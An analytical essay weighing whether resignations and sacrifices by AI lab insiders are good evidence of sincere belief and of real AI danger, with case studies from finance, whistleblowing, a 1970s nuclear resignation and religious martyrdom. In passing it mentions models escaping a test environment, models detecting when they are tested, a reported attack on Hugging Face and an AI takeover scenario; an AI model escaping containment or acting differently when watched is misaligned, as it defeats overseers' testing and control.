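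Anyone who resigns after Coxon can judge their own prospects from his example. In the same invented case, the researcher would gain by leaving if the chance of fame were above 30 percent. The real chance is probably far lower, because Coxon's timing was unusual and a second such warning is less newsworthy than the first. But people who leave now can reasonably expect more interest from journalists than Sharma could, so their resignations should be discounted slightly more as evidence. This extra discount should not apply to Leike, Sharma or anyone else who left before September 2026.

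Fame is also unpleasant for many people. Lambert reports that several factions in the AI world scapegoated Coxon, attacking him over personal matters and even his account's metadata. Kokotajlo dreaded press attention before he got any, and for someone like that, publicity is a drawback of speaking out.

### Esteem, access and new work

Researchers can predict their peers' esteem much better than fame, because they know what their friends admire. When Kokotajlo described his refusal online, strangers thanked him, and when Coxon resigned, established researchers who knew him vouched for his intentions. Anyone who had spent a year on a safety team could have foreseen these reactions. Such approval could easily make up for the effort of writing a farewell letter, but it would make up for losing most of a family's wealth only if the person valued it enormously.

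Coxon also gained access to politicians. He was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council was considering a package of bills on AI safeguards. Menin had urged AI whistleblowers in general to testify, so people who leave AI labs later can be more confident that politicians will hear them than that they will get 100 million views.

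Kokotajlo's influence came from what he wrote after leaving. His nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build AGI by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. 80,000 Hours reports that about a million people visited its web page in the first few weeks and that video versions had millions of views. Most long essays about AI risk are debated briefly on specialist forums and then forgotten, so he could not have expected such a large audience in 2024.

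Some of that success still came from his refusal. When introducing him, the 80,000 Hours host mentioned the equity he had risked, and listeners presumably trusted him more for it. But readers were mainly interested in the forecast, and running a nonprofit probably pays far less than OpenAI does.

Influence of this kind should also count against him less than money would. Money is worth about as much to someone who thinks AI is harmless as to someone who thinks it is deadly, but a platform for warning people about AI is worth much more to the second person. A reward that appeals mainly to believers draws few other people out of the labs, so leaving is still good evidence of the belief. The exception is a person who enjoys having influence whatever the subject, and politics and journalism attract many such people.

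### A hedge fund built on an essay

Aschenbrenner's reward was mostly money. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AGI might arrive and what the United States stood to lose by falling behind, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, were among its first backers. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, and it had gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of that year, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025). It bought shares in chip makers, power companies and other businesses likely to profit from AI, and bet against industries that might fall behind.

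Hedge fund managers have traditionally charged about 2 percent of assets a year, plus a share of any profits. At that rate, $1.5 billion in assets would bring in $30 million a year before the share of profits, thirty times the equity Aschenbrenner says he gave up at OpenAI.

The fund kept growing until it nearly collapsed in July 2026. It had reached $45 billion in capital and was borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). With three dollars borrowed, each dollar of capital supports four dollars of shares, so a 10 percent fall in prices costs the fund 40 percent of its capital. That month, investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and shares in memory-chip makers, among the fund's main holdings, fell by 30 percent. Rival traders bet that Aschenbrenner would have to sell.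 His banks demanded more collateral, and he sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further.

On 30 July the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10 percent below the market price. The fund paid off its lenders and survived with about $10 billion, including its stake in Anthropic. It had lost 67 percent in the month, which would have reduced $45 billion to about $15 billion, not $10 billion, so the $45 billion was probably an earlier peak.

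By the end of September the fund had lost 65 percent for the quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, which implies that it had grown more than fivefold between January and June. After Anthropic's listing in November, about 70 percent of the fund's portfolio was in listed shares and the rest in private companies. Aschenbrenner has told investors that he is managing risk more carefully and may reduce the Anthropic holding. The fund's current value is unclear because the performance figures predate both the fall in AI shares in October and the rise in Anthropic's shares above their offering price.

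Sholto Douglas, a friend of Aschenbrenner's who works at Anthropic, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was in effect saying with the fund, "I am literally putting my money where my mouth is." Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund in 2025, which is strong evidence that he expected AI to improve quickly and make a great deal of money. It is not evidence that he expected a catastrophe, because a bet on AI shares pays out only if there is still a working stock market.

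A fear of extinction should hardly affect which shares someone buys. Suppose that over ten years AI shares will triple and other shares will double, provided humanity survives. An investor certain of survival would buy AI shares. An investor who puts the chance of survival at 50 percent, and counts shares as worthless after extinction, would halve both expected values, to 1.5 and 1 times the original investment. AI shares are still the better choice, so the two investors' portfolios don't show which of them fears extinction.

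Some of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues treat the fund as evidence against him. One told Goldman that he either no longer thinks the existential risk "is a big deal or he is arguably being disingenuous". Another critic, who used to work on strategy in the effective altruism movement, objected that a fund of this size gives AI companies a meaningful amount of capital. That objection is stronger for a stake in a private company than for listed shares, which a fund usually buys from other investors. The fund could also be consistent with sincere concern about the risk. Aschenbrenner may think that others will build AI with or without his money, and that a rich and successful investor has a better chance of influencing how they do it. Douglas describes the fund in roughly those terms, as a way to gain a credible voice in finance. People make a similar argument for staying at an AI lab, and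 in both cases it justifies a choice that also serves their own interests.

### Repaying people who speak out

In 2024, before it was clear that Kokotajlo would keep his equity, simeon_c, a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed that AI safety funders pay Kokotajlo for refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. The user thought that covering his full loss might be too much for the funders, but wanted them to pay something to reward him and encourage people who left later to refuse as well. Another participant thought the payment might be worthwhile even if Kokotajlo's sacrifice had not been, because people who left later might be less willing to bear such a loss.

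Compensation makes it easier to speak, but it also makes speaking weaker evidence of belief. Suppose 100 people who believe AI is dangerous and 100 who don't leave a lab that cancels the equity of anyone who refuses to sign an agreement to stay silent. Only 4 of the believers and 1 of the non-believers refuse, so a refusal raises the chance that a person is a believer from 50 to 80 percent. If a fund then promises to repay lost equity in full, perhaps 40 believers and 20 non-believers refuse. The public can hear from 60 former employees instead of 5, but a refusal raises the chance only to 67 percent.

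Kokotajlo refused without expecting to be paid for it, so paying him afterwards would not have weakened his refusal as evidence of what he believed. But simeon_c also wanted to encourage people who left later to refuse, which works only if they expect to be paid. Their refusals would then be weaker evidence of what they believe.

Someone else in the discussion suggested suing OpenAI instead, because they doubted that a court would uphold the company's power to take back vested equity. A ruling against OpenAI would have protected every former employee, including those who never heard about a compensation fund, and donors would not have been paying for the company's bad behaviour. Refusing would also have cost nothing, which would have made it even weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than a subsidised refusal. Altman soon promised not to cancel vested equity, which achieved much of what the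 lawsuit was meant to do.

The weaker evidence is acceptable if the people who are free to speak know something that others can check. A failed safety test or a suppressed memo is just as damning when the person who reveals it was well paid to do so. Compensation does more harm when a former employee can offer only a sincere opinion, because the public then has to trust the person's motives.

### What whistleblowers lose

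American law already offers money for one kind of disclosure that others can check. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals that a company has defrauded the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Journal of Finance*, 2010) used searches of about 800 news articles per case to identify who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed 17 percent, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In health care, where such rewards are more likely because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

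In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given very different duties because they spoke up. Many said they would not do it again. In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. A few became rich, and those who won claims under the False Claims Act received $46.7 million on average. Dyck and colleagues warn that studying people who came forward understates how much whistleblowers stand to lose, because those who expected the worst would have kept quiet.

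Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that the often-cited 82 percent figure comes from only 17 people. They examined more than 5,000 lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012, and traced what happened to as many as 1,168 of the whistleblowers. Retaliation was common in this group too. The whistleblowers reported being fired in more than a third of cases and facing no retaliation in only 21 percent.

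The whistleblowers' later careers were better than the earlier study would suggest. Among 89 with profiles on a professional networking site, finding a new job took about a year on average, and 52 percent found one at least as good as their old job. People whose careers had collapsed may have been less likely to keep a profile. Whistleblowers' long-term income was about 8.6 percent, or $6,500 a year, lower than that of similar colleagues at the same company. Dey and colleagues estimated income from typical earnings in a person's neighbourhood, so they would have missed a loss that did not make someone move. They put the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover the estimated loss for 21 years.

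They also found that larger rewards did not mainly attract baseless claims. When appeals courts made whistleblowing more lucrative in some districts, lawsuits there rose by 6.9 percent, and a slightly larger share settled. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to compensate lab employees, but the False Claims Act has a safeguard that simeon_c's proposal lacks. The Act pays only if the government recovers money, so a whistleblower needs evidence, whereas nobody can similarly check whether a former researcher is really afraid.

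Unlike these whistleblowers, most people who leave AI labs over safety have no fraud to report, so they can't claim a share of a settlement. An employer can't fire someone who has already resigned, although OpenAI's old exit terms let it punish people in another way. Lab researchers are also in much greater demand. Over a third of the whistleblowers with online profiles changed industry for their next job, whereas Leike joined a competitor within a month of resigning. People who leave labs therefore probably suffer less retaliation than people who expose fraud, but they can forfeit far more money just by leaving.

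Aschenbrenner's case is the closest to ordinary whistleblowing, although Goldman reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the security concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation".

### Checking a reward

To judge whether a reward was foreseeable, it helps to consider only what had happened to similar people before the decision. When Coxon resigned, the best precedents were Leike and Sharma, whose experience suggested that resigning would bring a few million views and a week of press coverage. Aschenbrenner had more reason to think he could raise money. Before OpenAI fired him, he had reportedly met two of his fund's first backers, Patrick Collison in 2021 and Nat Friedman in 2023. Some former colleagues suspect he was already preparing the fund while at OpenAI, because he launched it so quickly.

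It also matters whether the person sought the reward. Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have, since he wrote at the time that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say. Coxon did seek attention, but anyone who wants to warn the public has to, so this counts against him only slightly. A reward that the warning doesn't require is a better reason for suspicion, as with Aschenbrenner, who could have published his essay without starting a fund.

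The most useful check is whether the person would have gained more by keeping quiet. Coxon could have waited two months for his first shares and then moved to another lab without speaking out. Kokotajlo could have signed the agreement and been sure of his equity. Leike would have earned about the same at Anthropic if he had left OpenAI without criticising it, so his criticism cost him little unless OpenAI had punished him for it. Aschenbrenner made a lot of money afterwards, but he could probably have signed, kept nearly $1 million and started the same fund, as long as he did not criticise OpenAI. The fund is therefore a poor explanation of why he refused, unless the story of his dismissal helped him to win over investors.

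## Ideology and shared conviction

Some observers attribute the insiders' behaviour to ideology rather than money or fame. In *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, Olson (2026) wrote that concern about existential risk had become "a kind of ideology" at the company, with Dario Amodei as its high priest. She thought this sense of mission partly explained how fast Anthropic works, so she did not mean the description purely as criticism.

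Someone seeking status can warn about AI without believing the warning, but someone moved by an ideology usually believes it. If Olson is right, Anthropic's staff mostly mean what they say, but they may have learned to fear AI from a book or a friend rather than from anything they saw at work. If most of them learned it from the same few people, their agreement is also much weaker evidence of danger than the agreement of the same number of independent witnesses.

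### Effective altruists and rationalists

Many worried insiders have ties to two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to give money and effort where they will do the most measurable good, and many have concluded that this means preventing an AI catastrophe. Rationalists gather on LessWrong and similar forums and try to reason more carefully than most people. They took much of their thinking about AI from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

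No public survey counts how many lab employees belong to either community. The best available figure comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, but only about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's staff of about 2,000.

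The true share is probably several times higher, because most people who sympathise with a movement do not attend any one conference. Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell of Anthropic have signed a public pledge to give at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. Transformer guesses that dozens of their colleagues, perhaps hundreds, have signed too, though even 200 would be only a tenth of the staff. More employees have social ties to the movement than belong to it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main organisations and now works at Anthropic, wrote that many employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community".

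Worry about AI is now common well outside these circles. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced models. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people who were highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Believers can conclude that sceptics have not properly considered the arguments that AI is dangerous. The people who study those arguments may also be mostly those already inclined to accept them.

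Public argument can produce the belief that AI is dangerous without any information from inside a lab. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20 percent lowered it. The audience chose to come, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

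### Believing before the job or because of it

When an insider came to believe that AI is dangerous strongly affects what outsiders can infer from that belief. Alexander links to a 62-page debate on AI risk between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others from October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology. The debate is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere. It also shows that his fear did not originate in anything he learned at OpenAI or Anthropic, so outsiders can infer little from his fear alone about what those companies have found.

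An invented example shows the difference. Suppose employees see either alarming or reassuring things inside a lab, and an outsider wants to know which. The table gives the chance of each outcome after an employee has worked there for two years.

| Employee | If the evidence is alarming | If it is reassuring | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined as a believer and still believes | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
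| Joined as a sceptic and now believes | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Joined as a believer and no longer believes | 5% | 20% | 0.25 |

Most people who arrive convinced stay convinced whatever they find, so their continued fear is almost uninformative. A sceptic who changes their mind has probably responded to something, but that could be pressure from colleagues. If social pressure were strong enough to convert 25 percent of sceptics at a lab with reassuring evidence and 40 percent at one with alarming evidence, the ratio between the two conversion rates would fall from 3 to 1.6. Outsiders are also less likely to hear about believers who quietly stopped worrying than about converts, because a former believer has much less reason to call a journalist.

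Coxon is a mixed case. According to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* profile, he came across Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence at school and later joined London's rationalist community. But he then spent three years at OpenAI making models more capable. When members of its safety team began to leave, he noticed but was not alarmed, and assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary.

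Events in the summer of 2026 changed Coxon's mind. In July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon reported similar incidents. In late August the research organisation METR revealed that OpenAI's case was worse than people had thought. Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even safety work "felt like being complicit in the race".

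He therefore resembles the convert in the table more than Amodei does, which makes his alarm more informative. But the companies and METR had published much of what alarmed him, so outsiders can study those incidents directly instead of inferring them from his resignation. His friends also had some influence. Kokotajlo urged him towards the decision on a walk through the Berkeley campus, and an act that one believer encourages in another should count for somewhat less as evidence, as a copied act does. Joe Benton, one of the researchers who backed Coxon's account in September, had been his teammate at the International Mathematical Olympiad. ChinaTechNews reports that Benton had quit Anthropic in August with a warning of his own. If so, he was no longer an employee when he backed the account.

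### Why strict groups demand sacrifices

A community can also encourage sacrifice directly. The economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why some religious groups flourish while making demands that seem pointless, such as odd clothing or a ban on ordinary pleasures. His paper *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) treats a religion as a club whose members benefit from one another's enthusiasm. Such a club attracts free-riders, who enjoy the company and the help but contribute little. They are hard to identify, but demands for sacrifice drive them away.

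Suppose a commune has 50 committed members and 50 half-hearted ones, who eat the meals but avoid the cooking. Belonging is worth $8,000 a year to a committed member. If everyone else were committed, it would be worth $20,000 to a committed member and $6,000 to a half-hearted one. The commune then requires clothes so strange that they cost each member $10,000 a year in lost income. Half-hearted members would lose at least $4,000 a year by staying, so they leave. Committed members now gain $10,000 a year after the cost of the clothes, $2,000 more than before. They also put more time into the commune because the clothes leave them fewer opportunities outside it.

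This calculation doesn't depend on whether the commune's doctrine is true. An experiment that Oxford University Press (2013) described on its blog had no doctrine at all. Volunteers could keep their money or put it into a group fund, which the experimenters increased for the benefit of all the members. They also chose which group to join, and in "high sacrifice" groups they received only 55 cents for each dollar they kept. Free-riders tended to avoid those groups, and the people who joined had more reason to contribute.

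Iannaccone's model fits AI labs badly. The groups it describes keep out half-hearted people by requiring members to make sacrifices, whereas a lab that pays staff over $1 million a year in shares attracts such people. Anthropic does try to screen for conviction. Meyer, in *Mission as Management*, calls the company's interview question about losing the value of one's stock a filter, but candidates give up nothing by saying yes. To screen people as the model describes, Anthropic would have to make them give something up, for instance by paying much less than its rivals.

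It fits the surrounding communities better, since many of their members do make real sacrifices. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than his income that year, mostly to political candidates who support AI regulation. Even in these communities, the demands seem largely optional. Coxon identifies with rationalist thinking but rejects the veganism and polyamory associated with the movement.

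Protest resignations are even harder to explain as a requirement of membership. If these communities required them, many members would resign in protest, but few do. Hubinger stayed at a lab and Christiano joined a lab's board, and both kept their influence among safety researchers. Iannaccone's model therefore gives little reason to think that Kokotajlo or Coxon acted to keep a place in these communities, although both could expect their approval.

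### Three engineers at General Electric

In February 1976, three engineers resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. All three belonged to a group that closely fits Iannaccone's model. Gregory Minor had designed safety and control systems for nuclear plants, and Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms. Dale Bridenbaugh had led an industry review of reactor containments, the structures meant to hold in radiation after an accident. They told the press they would work full time for Proposition 15, a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power in California.

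In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) wrote that nuclear power and nuclear weapons had become a "serious danger to the future of all life". On technical grounds, he thought the industry could not prevent major accidents or sabotage and had no safe way to store its waste. He also objected on moral grounds, for example to the selfishness of leaving that waste to thousands of later generations. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shaken him badly. His son later told Guernica that a worker looking for leaks with a candle set the electrical system alight, and that the backup systems also failed because all the wires ran through one tunnel.

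The engineers' group was the Creative Initiative Foundation, a religious movement of prosperous, educated couples based in Palo Alto. In *Saving the Earth*, a history based on the movement's private papers, Gelber and Cook (1990) use Iannaccone's model to describe the group. Members gave up their churches, alcohol and most of their free time, and leaders told them to break off contact with couples who left. In return they got a close community and a sense that they were saving the world. After turning against nuclear power in 1975, the movement suspended most of its other work to campaign for Proposition 15.

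Opponents of the measure exploited this connection, and some portrayed the campaign as a conspiracy by Creative Initiative. Time's *The San Jose Three*, published soon after the resignations, reported that some scientists suspected a political motive for the timing. They had grounds to, since according to Time the three had decided in December to resign, then waited and planned the announcement "for maximum effect" with James Burch, a fellow member who ran the campaign group Project Survival. General Electric said the three had never raised any broad concern with management, though the engineers said they had told their superiors.

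None of this shows that the men were pretending, and Time wrote that "no one doubted" their sincerity. The connection matters more to whether they reached their views independently. Gelber and Cook write that each man decided on his own to leave the industry and that the three then chose to act together. But Bridenbaugh admitted that the group's classes and discussions might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. Their agreement was therefore stronger evidence than one engineer's opinion, but weaker than agreement among three engineers who had never met.

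The movement's treatment of other members also shows that people in an ideological group do not always share its beliefs. Some engineers who opposed Proposition 15 said they had been told to support it or leave, though the movement later withdrew the ultimatum. Another member who worked in the nuclear industry thought a coercive law contradicted the group's principles, but promised to "act with totality in whatever direction we proceed". His campaigning alone would have given a false impression of what he thought of the measure.

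The three who resigned expected to lose a great deal. Minor had three children and no prospect of another job in the industry, and his son remembers that he was ready to become an electrician. The movement may have made the risk easier to bear, since two years earlier it had organised help for members who lost their jobs in a slump. But activists, legislators and foreign governments wanted the engineers' advice, and the three set up a consulting firm. Minor also advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about a near-meltdown. He therefore lost much less than he had expected to, as Kokotajlo seems to have done.

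Congress began hearings on their claims within weeks, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976) runs to 1,797 pages. Californians rejected Proposition 15 that June. Twelve days after *The China Syndrome* opened, a valve stuck and operators misread the coolant level, which led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. General Electric had not built that reactor, but the accident supported Minor's view that human error could defeat a careful design.

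Bridenbaugh's more specific worry was the Mark I, a General Electric containment. He told ABC News that his 1975 review found its designers had not allowed for the sudden forces that a loss of coolant could produce (Mosk, 2011). Mosk also quotes a senior federal regulator who said in 1986 that he lacked "the same warm feeling" about General Electric's containments as about larger ones. In 2011 a tsunami cut off the power for cooling at Fukushima in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Three reactors melted down and radiation escaped. General Electric maintained that the design had performed safely for over 40 years.

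After the Fukushima accident, the resignations looked more prophetic than they were. Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* said the three had resigned over the failings of the Mark I, the reactor design used there, and NBC Bay Area said they feared it would be unstable in an earthquake. Minor's letter mentions neither the Mark I nor earthquakes. It warns of a danger to all life on Earth, and no reactor accident in the fifty years since has come close to that. Each man resigned over a whole set of beliefs, and his sacrifice was equally good evidence that he held all of them, but some turned out to be much better founded than others.

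### The argument from martyrdom

Defenders of Christianity have long argued that people do not suffer for what they know to be false. In a famous 1794 version of the argument, the English clergyman William Paley wrote that the apostles accepted danger and hardship for saying they had seen miracles. He reasoned that they must have believed their story, since nobody would do that for one they had made up, and that they could hardly have been mistaken, since they claimed to have been there.

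The first half of the argument is strong. Iannaccone's *The Market for Martyrs* reports that studies have not found depression, obsession or other irrationality behind religious self-sacrifice. This counters the objection that people who seek out suffering are unwell, and that their acts are therefore little evidence of what a sane person believes. Likewise, a researcher who gives up a fortune over AI need not be unwell.

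The second half depends entirely on what the person could have known. An apostle who claimed to have seen an event could have been lying or mistaken, and suffering for the claim makes lying unlikely. A Christian martyred two centuries later had only heard about the event, so that death shows how firmly the martyr believed the story but adds nothing to the testimony of the people who passed it on. Camping's followers were in the same position as the later martyr, since they sincerely trusted one man's mistaken reading of the Bible.

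AI insiders often report what they have observed and forecast what will happen in the same interview. Coxon is describing his daily work when he says that models now detect when someone is testing them, but he is forecasting when he says that AI could kill everyone by 2030. His sacrifice makes it unlikely that he is lying about either, but an honest researcher is much less likely to be wrong about their daily work than about a forecast.

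### From sincerity to danger

An insider's sincere belief that AI is dangerous is evidence of danger only if the insider would have been less likely to hold it had AI been safe. Suppose an outsider sees a 10 percent chance that a model escaped from a lab's test environment and a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that an honest engineer who was present would report an escape 90 percent of the time if it happened, and would mistakenly report one 1 percent of the time if it did not. The report is 90 times as likely if the escape happened, so it should raise the outsider's estimate from 10 to 91 percent. Now suppose that 60 percent of engineers would expect a catastrophe if one were coming, and 40 percent would expect one even if it were not. An engineer's expectation of catastrophe is then only 1.5 times as likely if one is coming, so it should raise the outsider's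 estimate only from 10 to 14 percent.

Private knowledge could raise the second ratio, but there is some reason to doubt that insiders have much that bears on extinction. Alexander answers the charge of marketing by saying that outside experts are just as concerned as people inside the companies. If people with no access to unreleased models are equally afraid, access does not seem to add much to the fear. Samuel Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority at Anthropic suggests otherwise, and would be valuable evidence if the company published figures.

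Insiders' private knowledge is more useful on narrower questions. Hubinger is in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he says it doesn't have one. An outsider can accept this almost at face value and still disagree with him about the odds of extinction, which also depend on how governments react and how fast the technology improves.

On those broader questions, an insider's record of judgement matters more than access, and the records are mixed. Coxon says he spent years expecting governments to step in when necessary, which he no longer takes for granted. Goedecke thinks the behaviour of current AI agents seems to vindicate many early worries that once sounded like science fiction, but adds that today's models are far more like humans than the alien minds in the old scenarios. He recalls that in the late 2000s the most popular account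 of extinction involved self-replicating nanotechnology. He now considers an engineered virus the most plausible method. People who believe AI is dangerous can fairly say that their argument never depended on one method, since a much more capable opponent could win in many ways, but their conclusion is hard to test if they keep it whenever the explanation changes.

Eminent researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, so their eminence cannot settle the question. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could be catastrophic, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he is not worried. All three may be sincere, but at least one of them is badly wrong about the danger.
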